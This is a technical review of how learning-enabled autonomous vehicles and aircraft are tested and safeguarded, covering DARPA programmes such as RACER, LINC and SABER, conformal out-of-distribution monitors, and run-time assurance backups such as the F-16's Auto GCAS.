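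Conditional value at risk is an objective between the average and the worst case. It is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, which for a normal distribution is about 1.8 standard deviations worse than the mean. Developers can move it towards the worst case by shrinking the fraction they count. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to let operators set how cautiously an off-road vehicle treats uncertain ground.

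### From simulation to hardware

A controller trained in simulation can fail on a real vehicle because the simulator was wrong about sensing, planning or control. The examples in *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) include a robot that no longer recognises an object in different light, a planner that becomes overconfident because simulated scenarios are too predictable, and a four-legged robot that runs smoothly in simulation but loses its stability in mud.

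Hardware adds problems that a simulator may omit. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drove itself off-road at 6 to 10 metres per second. Repeated deployments showed that reliability also depended on compensating for delays, keeping the computer cool and being able to repair the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second means the truck acts on an image taken a metre back.

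One response is to build a more realistic simulator. DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) is instead testing the hypothesis that learned behaviour will transfer faster and more widely if it is trained in many crude simulators and a few detailed ones. The simulators share "semantic anchors", the programme's term for concepts that stay the same when appearances change. Doors look different, for example, but all of them provide access.

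Noorani and colleagues argue that learning in a highly detailed simulator takes too long for the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle, and that a learner can overfit to the simulated physics. DARPA hopes to transfer autonomy to the real world on the same day, whereas traditional approaches take weeks or months.

The programme planned two contests. One was a race between autonomous cars, in which teams would have to adapt quickly to conditions such as an unexpected level of tyre friction. The other would give robots a mission description, such as finding the injured people in blue shirts at a disaster scene. In its first phase, held entirely in simulation, each team would have an hour to explore unseen indoor and outdoor environments before its system received a new task. In the second phase, a four-legged robot would work at an undisclosed real site after eight hours of practice. A matching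 simulation would let the evaluators measure how much performance the robot lost at the real site.

The design is demanding because the teams cannot prepare for a particular site. However, the 2025 paper describes only plans and likely measures, and DARPA does not appear to have published contest results since. Researchers who run the programme, including its DARPA manager, wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment of the hypothesis. Shared concepts seem more promising for perception and planning than for control, because knowing what a door is for does not help a robot predict how its feet will slip in mud. The *Sim2Val* study found that legged robots are a hard case.

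### RACER and driving on unfamiliar ground

DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) began in 2021 and developed off-road driving software that could run on different vehicles without GPS or a detailed map. Its best public test on unfamiliar terrain took place in Texas in late 2023. The two competing teams had never worked in the area or seen sensor data from it, had no practice before the official courses began, and could improve their software only on site during the experiment.

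DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 successful runs on courses of 3 to 10 miles. Uncrewed vehicles covered over 150 miles at up to 30 miles per hour, and DARPA describes the results at night as equivalent. It does not give the number of interventions or unsuccessful runs. Even if there were no interventions in 150 miles, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would still be about one per 50 miles, treating each mile as an independent trial.

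Later evidence is more operational but no more precise. In November 2025 soldiers at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. DARPA's *RACER's Finish Line* (2026) also reports a final experiment at Fort Irwin, but the programme had already tested there in 2022 and 2023, so that site was a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar ground than Texas had been. The programme manager, Stuart Young, says that retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of the usual weeks. DARPA does not say how well the vehicles drove before and after retraining. Repeating the tests after retraining also adds to the time needed to adapt to new terrain.

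RACER's perception software predicts terrain that the sensors cannot see, much as a driver assumes that the road continues beyond the top of a hill. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a similar off-road example. At high speed, a laser scanner returns few measurements of the trail ahead, so a learned component fills the gaps to let the vehicle keep a steady speed. The filled-in area is still a guess based on earlier terrain, and it could show a hidden ditch as drivable ground.

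Other researchers use the camera to predict how the ground will change the vehicle's motion. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Gibson, Alavilli and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model on hundreds of kilometres of driving data from RACER. Recorded data can show whether the predictions were accurate, but not how a vehicle relying on them would have driven.

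### Learning from the ground while driving

SALON, an Army-funded method separate from RACER, lets a vehicle learn about terrain as it drives. A large network, pretrained on general images, describes each patch of ground in the camera's view. As the vehicle crosses a patch, accelerometers and suspension sensors measure how rough it is. The software stores the description with the measured roughness and the vehicle's speed, and uses these records to predict the roughness of similar ground ahead. It also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions and sets a speed limit for each patch.

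The researchers drove a full-size all-terrain vehicle for five laps of a figure-of-eight course with each method. A safety driver intervened to prevent damage. The table shows each method's total interventions and average speed over the five laps.

| Method | Interventions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules about terrain shape | 23 | 4.7 |
| Image network that sorts terrain into classes | 22 | 3.6 |
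| Learned roughness, fixed after training | 19 | 4.0 |
| Learned from human driving, fixed after training | 4 | 4.8 |
| SALON, low roughness limit | 3 | 3.6 |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 4 | 4.4 |

Sivaprakasam and colleagues say that SALON outperformed the other methods on every measure except speed. At the lower roughness limit, however, SALON needed three interventions and its best competitor needed four, which is too small a difference to show that SALON was better. At the higher limit, they needed the same number. The stronger result is that SALON, after less than a minute of experience, matched a method trained beforehand on what the researchers estimate was 100 to 1,000 times more data. At the lower limit, all three of SALON's interventions came in the first two laps. Since the course did not change, this shows that SALON learned one place quickly, and a series of new courses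 would be a better test of adaptation.

A vehicle can learn that gravel is rough by driving over it, but some hazards, such as trees, are unsafe to learn about by experience. SALON therefore needed a person to click on one tree in an image, after which it treated similar-looking objects as obstacles. It also avoided objects unlike anything in its reference data. The next section covers how such objects are detected.

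Learning continuously can also erase useful knowledge. If the software always deletes its oldest records, a long drive through grass may remove everything it had learned about gravel. SALON instead deletes records of the most common combination of terrain and speed. In three sample drives, this kept the stored records between 20% and 38% further apart on average, so they covered a wider range of conditions.

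### LINC and control after damage

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme aims to let a damaged or modified vehicle update its control laws in real time after events its designers did not predict. By March 2024 the programme had tested phone-sized hardware on Army robots at a Sandia test range, according to DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024).

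If the vehicle on gravel commands a correction of 1 metre but moves only 0.5 metres, it can adapt by inferring that *g* = 0.5 and commanding another metre to remove the remaining error. But it would still be 0.5 metres off the path after the first correction. If the edge of the pavement were 0.4 metres from the path, it would adapt too late, whereas the worst-case controller would stay on the pavement.

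Adding a camera can shorten this delay. Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, developed such a controller with LINC funding. It represents the effect of the ground as

*d* ≈ (*θ*₁*Φ*₁ + *θ*₂*Φ*₂ + *θ*₃*Φ*₃ + *θ*₄*Φ*₄) *u*,

where *u* is the command and *d* the difference between the expected and actual motion. A neural network calculates the four terms *Φ* from the camera image and the vehicle's state, and the engineers freeze it after training. During the drive, the controller adjusts only the four numbers *θ*, using the errors in its predictions and in its path. The image gives an early estimate of how the ground will behave, and the adjustment corrects it when ground that looks familiar behaves differently.

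Researchers tested a small tracked robot on two slopes, one of flat stones and one of loose soil covered with gravel. They compared a controller that used terrain information to adapt with one that adapted without it. Each controller drove the route five times, and the researchers raked the gravel between runs. The robot's typical distance from the intended path was 0.130 metres without terrain information and 0.061 metres with it, a reduction of 53%. On the stones, where the robot hardly slipped, the two controllers performed about equally.

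The network had learned from 20 minutes of driving on the same slopes, so this experiment shows the value of recognising known terrain rather than the ability to handle new terrain. In simulation, Lupu and colleagues also tried ground that looked like the training terrain but had different grip. The controller had to adjust more but still made smaller errors than the comparison. It also coped when they darkened every image uniformly to simulate night, although this did not reproduce the headlight glare, deep shadows and noisier images of a real night.

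The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it lies within a fixed bound. The size of that bound depends partly on how well the four terms can describe the actual disturbance, so the guarantee does not mean that a given vehicle will stay within a specific number of metres of its intended trajectory after damage of any kind.

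In a demonstration in late 2025, Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with two MIT laboratories to keep a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat in position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The team introduced wind, a thruster failure and simulated suction between the two hulls, then measured how long the smaller boat stayed in a defined safe zone.

| Control | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
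|---|---|---|
| Human operator alone | 63% | – |
| Operator with AI compensating for disturbances | 82% | 34% |
| AI steers, operator sets speed and position | 94% | 61% |

The 34% figure comes from Unmanned Systems Technology, and the others come from Aurora. Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% to 6%, a large difference if the figures are reliable. Aurora does not say how many runs or operators were involved. It also averages the results across all hazards, so the boat may have handled wind much better than a failed thruster.

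### SABER and deliberate deception

Random tests are a poor guide to how well a system will resist an adversary. A weakness that appears once in a million ordinary images may appear in every encounter if an opponent discovers how to trigger it. Multiplying the failure rates of a camera and a laser scanner also no longer gives a reliable estimate of how often both will fail, because an adversary can try to mislead them at the same time.

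Researchers have shown in general terms that attackers may corrupt training data, place misleading patterns in a scene or copy a model to study its weaknesses. DARPA notes that the experiments typically took place in simulation or well-controlled physical settings, and that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. It concludes that the operational risks remain largely unknown. The attacks may fail amid dust, movement and changing light, or fielded systems may have serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

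SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to assess fielded AI systems by forming a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told DARPA that no well-developed capability exists for this kind of assessment. He is particularly concerned about adversaries who combine attacks on the AI with other methods.

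DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a RACER vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner as one test system, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras as another. The red team must consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will give it different amounts of information about the systems to see how much inside knowledge matters. These choices make the tests more realistic than attacks on a single image classifier.

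SABER contracts were still being awarded in 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. No test results appear to be public, and a full account of successful attacks may never be published. RACER's driving results therefore don't show how the software performs when someone is trying to deceive it.

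### Reporting robustness as a curve

A single success rate hides where performance begins to fall. A robustness test should vary one condition in measured steps, including some beyond the expected limit, and show performance at each step. It should also mark the requirement and the point at which the system no longer meets it. For the vehicle on gravel, suppose the requirement is an error of at most 0.4 metres:

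| Grip *g* | Error after average training (m) | Error after worst-case training (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Requirement fails below | *g* = 0.60 | *g* = 0.45 |

The table shows that worst-case training widens the usable range but reduces accuracy on firm ground. It also gives the people who define the operational design domain a limit they can check by measuring grip before a mission. Senczyszyn and colleagues reported the delivery drone's success rates at different wind speeds in nearly this form, but without a required success rate.

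Real tests vary from run to run, so each point needs repeated trials and an error range. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time needs 59 runs without a failure. Testing at five levels of grip would therefore take 295 runs. The curve should also show speed, because a vehicle can avoid interventions by driving slowly. *TravSUITE* counts collisions separately from other interventions, because better planning can often free a vehicle that has stopped making progress but cannot undo a crash.

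Grip and wind have natural units, but a change from desert to forest does not. TIAMAT's planners propose measuring how similar two concepts or environments are in a network's internal representation. Such a scale could show that performance falls as places become less familiar, but a commander could not use a map to work out where a place falls on it. For deception, the horizontal axis could be the attacker's knowledge of the system, which SABER plans to vary.

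Separate performance curves for each condition can also make a vehicle look safer than it is when conditions combine. It might meet its requirement at dusk on firm ground and at noon on gravel, but fail at dusk on gravel because it can no longer recognise the loose surface in its camera images. Programmes therefore need to test the combinations likely on a mission, especially those in which one change hides information the vehicle needs to handle another.

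## Detecting in operation that conditions have left the training range

A robustness curve is useful during a mission only if someone knows which point on it matches the current conditions. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to estimate that point for camera images and other inputs that have no natural scale. A run-time monitor compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Much of the programme's conditional evidence depends on such monitors, and Neema listed detecting distribution shifts as one of the research challenges for the monitoring teams.

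### Why a network's own confidence is a poor alarm

An image classifier usually outputs a confidence for each class. It computes a raw score *s* for each class, then calculates that class's confidence as exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all classes. The confidences therefore add up to 100% and depend only on the differences between the scores.

A network trained to recognise only aircraft and ground vehicles has to divide its confidence between those two classes, even when it receives a picture of a person. Scores of 5 for "aircraft" and 2 for "ground vehicle" give 95% confidence in "aircraft", but so do scores of −5 and −8, which may mean that neither class fits. TaxiNet gives even less information, because it reports no confidence at all.

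Discarding low-confidence answers helps only partly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tuned a small object detector to find runways in synthetic landing images and discarded detections with confidence below 0.695. About 13% of the remaining detections were still wrong under a strict standard for how closely the predicted box had to match the runway.

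### Conformal anomaly detection

Vanderbilt University's team in Assured Autonomy built its monitors on a statistical method called inductive conformal anomaly detection. It has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of strangeness, which gives each input a score that should be higher the less the input resembles the training data.
2. Set aside *n* inputs from ordinary conditions that played no part in training, and score them. These form the calibration set.
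3. Score each new input in operation and compute *p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (*n* + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if *p* is at or below a chosen threshold.

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, which is low enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.05.

If the new input comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places give a *p* of 0.05 or less, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any measure of strangeness, so the 5% rate doesn't show how well the monitor detects real shifts. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also raise false alarms 5% of the time, but it would catch only 5% of real shifts.

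*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can measure the detection rate for out-of-scope uses in general, because no dataset represents everything outside a component's intended scope. The detection rate of a simple rule about one known condition is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses of a road-vehicle component occur outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those. The check therefore catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, whatever the rest are.

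For camera images, the measure of unfamiliarity has to be quick to compute. Searching for the most similar training images would require storing the whole training set on the vehicle. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained separate networks instead. One was a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar image. The other, deep support vector data description (SVDD), learns to map training images to points close to a fixed centre and scores a new image by its distance from that centre.

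Autoencoders also rebuild fine detail poorly, including detail that does not matter to the vehicle. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a refinement that gives more weight to errors in the parts of the image that influence the monitored network's output.

### The cost of one test per frame

A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor that tests each frame separately at a threshold of 0.05 raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour in normal conditions.

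A threshold of 1/36,000 would reduce this to one an hour. But *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the calibration set would need at least 35,999 images. The monitor would also miss a moderately strange scene, however long it lasted.

It is better to combine evidence over time than to judge each frame separately. One method starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by *k* *p*^(*k* − 1), where *p* is the frame's p-value and *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√*p*, so a *p* of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71 and a *p* of 0.04 gives 2.5. In normal conditions the factors average at most 1, so the product, called a martingale, has no tendency to grow. Ten frames in a row with a *p* of 0.04 multiply it by about 9,500. If the frames are independent, the chance that the product ever gets that high in normal conditions is at most one in 9,500.

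Even a low false-alarm rate can be troublesome when harmful shifts are rare. Suppose one taxi run in 1,000 has a harmful shift, and the monitor catches every harmful shift but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal runs. The crew would see about ten false alarms for each true alarm.

### Why consecutive frames break the guarantee

The 5% guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and new inputs would be equally probable in any order. Video frames do not meet this condition because each one closely resembles the one before it.

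If an aircraft stops in front of an unusual sign and ten nearly identical frames each give a *p* of 0.04, the product rises to 9,500 because the calculation counts one event, with a probability of about 4%, as ten separate events. Similarly, in one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, the autoencoder could not rebuild a speed-limit sign accurately, and the evidence rose until the car had passed it.

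Cai and Koutsoukos dealt with this in two ways. The autoencoder method generates several rebuilt versions of each frame and combines their *p*-values into one evidence score. The logarithm of each frame's score, minus a fixed allowance, is then added to a running total that never falls below zero. In one of their settings, the allowance is 6 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 156. A steady log score of 5 never raises an alarm, whereas a steady 20 adds 14 per frame and raises one after 12 frames. The SVDD method instead combines the latest 5 to 20 frames, on the assumption that they differ mainly by random noise. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that *p*-values from successive frames may not be independent, so the actual false-alarm rate has to be measured in tests.

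*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) treats a clip of 16 frames as a single input and takes only one clip from each calibration drive, so that the calibration clips are independent of each other. It measures how unfamiliar a clip is with a network that has to recognise how the clip was altered, for example whether it was reversed, shuffled or played at double speed, because the network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar footage. It can also detect a camera that has frozen on an ordinary image, which monitors that examine frames one at a time tend to miss.

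With 13 calibration drives, the smallest possible *p* is 1/14, or 0.071, so one test could never trigger an alarm at 0.05. CODiT therefore repeats the test 20 times with randomly chosen alterations and combines the results. For two independent *p*-values with product *t*, the combined value is *t*(1 − ln *t*), so two values of 0.071 give 0.032. However, the 20 results all come from the same clip, so a rare but harmless clip could make many of them small together. Kaur and colleagues say that the guarantee covers a sequence of clips only if each clip has a fresh calibration set, which is too slow in operation. They use a fixed set instead, and in their tests the average false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold.

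Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability. It predicts a range for some quantity, checks whether the true value fell inside, and adjusts the next range:

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ)

Here *δ* is the target rate of misses, *δ*ₜ sets the current range, *γ* is the step size and *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Each miss widens the next range. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average miss rate approaches the target no matter how the conditions change.

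The guarantee applies only in the long run. With a target of 5%, a starting value of 5% and *γ* = 0.01, the miss rate after *T* predictions can differ from the target by up to 0.96/(0.01*T*). At ten predictions a second, this limit is less than 0.3 percentage points after an hour, but after ten seconds it is 96 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. That is feasible for a vehicle's future position, which Lin and colleagues use to monitor trajectories, but TaxiNet has no immediate source for the true offset.

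### Vanderbilt's results

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors on emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour had to stop behind a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. It used a network that estimated the distance to the stationary car from camera images. The training images contained light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 92 of the 200 test drives, the rain rose above 20.

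Across the reported settings, the monitors missed none of the 92 shifts and raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal drives. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres in a second. Each drive ended at the alarm, so the results do not show how often the car could still have stopped in time.

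The low false-alarm count comes from very little driving. If each normal drive lasted seven seconds, like the one illustrated in the paper, the 108 drives add up to less than 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 14 an hour. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, and they mention no separate set of drives for this search. The rain changed only the images, not the road's grip.

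Later tests were less favourable to the autoencoder. Kaur and colleagues compared it with CODiT on simulated fog, snow and darkness. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 50%. The autoencoder scored between 51% and 53%, and CODiT between 97% and nearly 100%. Kaur and colleagues developed CODiT themselves, but their comparison shows that success with one kind of weather may not carry over to another.

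For the programme's aircraft work, Koutsoukos reports a test on airport images from Boeing. The training and calibration images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the monitor had to recognise people as unfamiliar. On 4,384 test images, the area under the curve was about 0.85, which means that the monitor would rate a randomly chosen ordinary image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen image of a person about 15% of the time. His slides also show underwater-vehicle cases, including one in which the vehicle lost the pipeline it was following, but give no detection or false-alarm rates for them. The project's web page, Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, sets a goal of very few missed problems and few false alarms, also without numbers.

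### Image statistics, internal activations and physical checks

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic landing images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay inside the operational design domain. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, edges and visual complexity with those of the training images. The third checked the runway detector's internal values just before its output, and rejected images whose values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

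The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together the monitors rejected 48% of those errors, but they also rejected images the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole set. In total they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The researchers then altered the images. The table gives the share of wrong and of correct images that two of the monitors rejected. A perfect monitor would reject 100% of the wrong images and 0% of the correct ones.

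| Images | Detector wrong | Image statistics: wrong / correct rejected | Internal values: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Strong sensor noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On unaltered images, the internal monitor could partly separate the detector's errors from its correct answers, while the monitor of image statistics did no better than chance. In heavy fog, the statistics monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Under strong noise, the internal monitor rejected a larger share of the images the detector got right than of those it got wrong, probably because the noise also disturbed the values the monitor relied on. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

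Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, look for more meaningful internal signals. They note that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation, but that there are no established methods for monitoring the last. They split the activity of a runway-finding network into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, as runway edges did, and as style if it was tied to one source, such as that source's colours.

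A simple classifier that checked for 34 of the patterns detected whether the runway was in the picture with an area under the curve of 0.96. However, the test images without a runway were crops from other parts of the same photographs. The result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has misplaced a visible runway's corners by a few pixels. By the paper's estimate, errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

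Geometry can expose some of these smaller errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, which leaves the equivalent of two coordinates for checking. If one corner is wrong, the four no longer fit a runway of known size. The check is weaker when the errors are correlated, because if the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, they may still fit the same runway seen from a slightly different place.

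The taxiing aircraft could use similar checks. It cannot move 5 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a jump of that size between two estimates must be an error. A constant bias of 2.5 metres would pass this test, and detecting it would require an independent measurement, such as an accurate satellite position. A military vehicle may lose satellite positioning when an opponent jams the signal.

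### Unusual inputs and harmful inputs

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their monitors against lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitors flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 caused a crash. The other 36 alarms still correctly identified novel conditions. The paper does not show how to tell from the images which attacks would cause a crash.

Lin and colleagues give a simpler example, a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the motion often became very unlike the training runs, but in many cases the controller still kept the pole safely upright. A monitor that stopped the cart whenever its motion looked unfamiliar would have stopped it unnecessarily in those cases.

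A network can also fail on familiar inputs. TaxiNet still strayed at the runway intersection after Fremont and colleagues had retrained it with many images of that stretch. A novelty monitor calibrated on the new training data would probably not have raised an alarm there. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) instead defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs the network gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. Retraining can change which inputs those are, so a monitor that suited the original network may not suit the retrained one.

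*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well five novelty detectors could predict when π0.5, a general-purpose robot control network, would fail at a task. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks already seen and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. On a physical robot, one of them scored between 0.63 and 0.78. A detector that scores 0.6 might catch 60% of failures but also interrupt 40% of the runs that would have succeeded.

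A novelty alarm is therefore better suited to warning that earlier evidence may no longer apply than to predicting an accident. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds that monitors need to catch slow changes, such as plants growing around a farm robot, as well as sudden ones, such as a lighting failure. It also notes that different alarms may call for different responses.

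### How much computing the monitors need

Neema asked proposers how they would keep the overhead of monitoring below 10% of the system's normal use of resources. His illustrative targets were 50% in Phase 1, 30% in Phase 2 and 10% in Phase 3. Cai and Koutsoukos measured their monitors on a desktop computer with a graphics processor:

| Software | Median time per frame | Relative to the braking system's perception network |
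|---|---|---|
| Perception network | 3.9 ms | 1 |
| SVDD monitor | 2.2 ms | 0.6 |
| Autoencoder monitor, 5 rebuilt images | 18.7 ms | 4.8 |
| Autoencoder monitor, 10 rebuilt images | 37.4 ms | 9.6 |
| Autoencoder monitor, 20 rebuilt images | 75.2 ms | 19 |

Only the SVDD monitor's times were similar to those of the monitored networks and short enough for real-time use, although the paper describes all of these times that way. The autoencoder took several times longer than the network it monitored, and with 20 rebuilt images it was too slow for the braking system's 50 milliseconds per frame.

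Neema's targets refer to the whole system, so they cannot be compared directly with the ratios in the table. For the SVDD monitor to stay below 10%, the rest of the vehicle's software would have to use more than 22 milliseconds of the same processor's time per frame, which is plausible for a vehicle with several networks. The autoencoder with ten rebuilt images would meet the target only if the other software used 374 milliseconds in each 50-millisecond frame, which is impossible on that computer. A vehicle with several learned components might also need a separate monitor for each one, usually on less powerful hardware. Monitors of internal activations avoid some of this computation by reusing values the network has already calculated. Dario and colleagues describe theirs as fast but give no timings.

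## Handing control to a backup in time

A monitor's alarm protects the vehicle only if something acts on it. In run-time assurance, the monitor can overrule a learning-enabled component and hand control to a backup controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified separately. The software repeats a short cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command or a plan.
2. The monitor predicts where the proposal would take the vehicle.
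3. If the backup could still recover from there, the monitor lets the proposal through.
4. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

The monitor approves a command for the next tenth of a second only if the backup can recover from the state the vehicle will be in afterwards. If the monitor rejects the following command, the backup therefore takes over from a state that has already been checked. This is true regardless of how the learned controller works.

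### The recoverable set and the time available

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

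For a vehicle that only has to brake, the set has a simple formula. At speed *v*, with a maximum braking rate *b*, the vehicle needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. If the obstacle is *d* metres away, the margin is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 100 metres away, *h* is 10 and the backup can still stop the vehicle in time. If it is 80 metres away, *h* is −10 and a collision is certain.

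Engineers can rarely write such a formula for an aircraft. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the aircraft stays within its limits until it reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as circling in a safe place. This works for complicated vehicles, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors the further ahead it extends. The monitor also checks the simulated flight only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

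Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at a closing speed of 100 metres per second. The system needs 2 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and the backup needs 10 seconds to manoeuvre. The distance required is

100 × (2 + 10) = 1,200 metres.

The handover must therefore begin at least 1,200 metres before the aircraft reach the protected distance, the minimum separation they have to keep. If that minimum is 600 metres, the handover must begin when they are 1,800 metres apart. The aircraft close the first 200 metres before the backup has any effect. The calculation is cautious, because a turn usually reduces the closing speed before the manoeuvre ends. But if both aircraft fly head-on at 100 metres per second, the closing speed doubles, and the 1,200 metres becomes 2,400.

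Slow detection leaves less time to hand control to the backup. Vanderbilt's monitors took between 0.6 and 1.04 seconds on average to detect heavy rain, up to about half of the 2 seconds allowed here.

### The precedent on the F-16

The US Air Force has had a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, though it backs up a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a software update by the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*.

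In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Mark Skoog, NASA's principal investigator for autonomy at its Armstrong centre, describes how the software decides when to take over. It senses the aircraft's state and the terrain, predicts an escape trajectory with its uncertainties, and determines whether it is time to evade. If so, it flies the escape itself. Avoiding collisions is one aim, and not impeding the pilot is another. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that reacted to every low pass would be useless to them.

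Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of the dive, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in just over three seconds. NASA credits the system with saving ten F-16 pilots and mentions an eleventh case awaiting review, though the total may have changed since.

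This is strong evidence that an automatic backup can take over in time, but it applies less well to learned controllers. One reason is that terrain does not move, so the monitor can look it up on a map, and the escape manoeuvre is nearly always the same. The other is that pilots seldom need rescuing. Suppose a backup fails once in 1,000 interventions. If a pilot needs it once in 100,000 flight hours, it will fail to prevent an accident about once in 100 million hours. If a learned controller needs it every 10 hours, it will fail to prevent one about once in 10,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller's safety rather than replace it.

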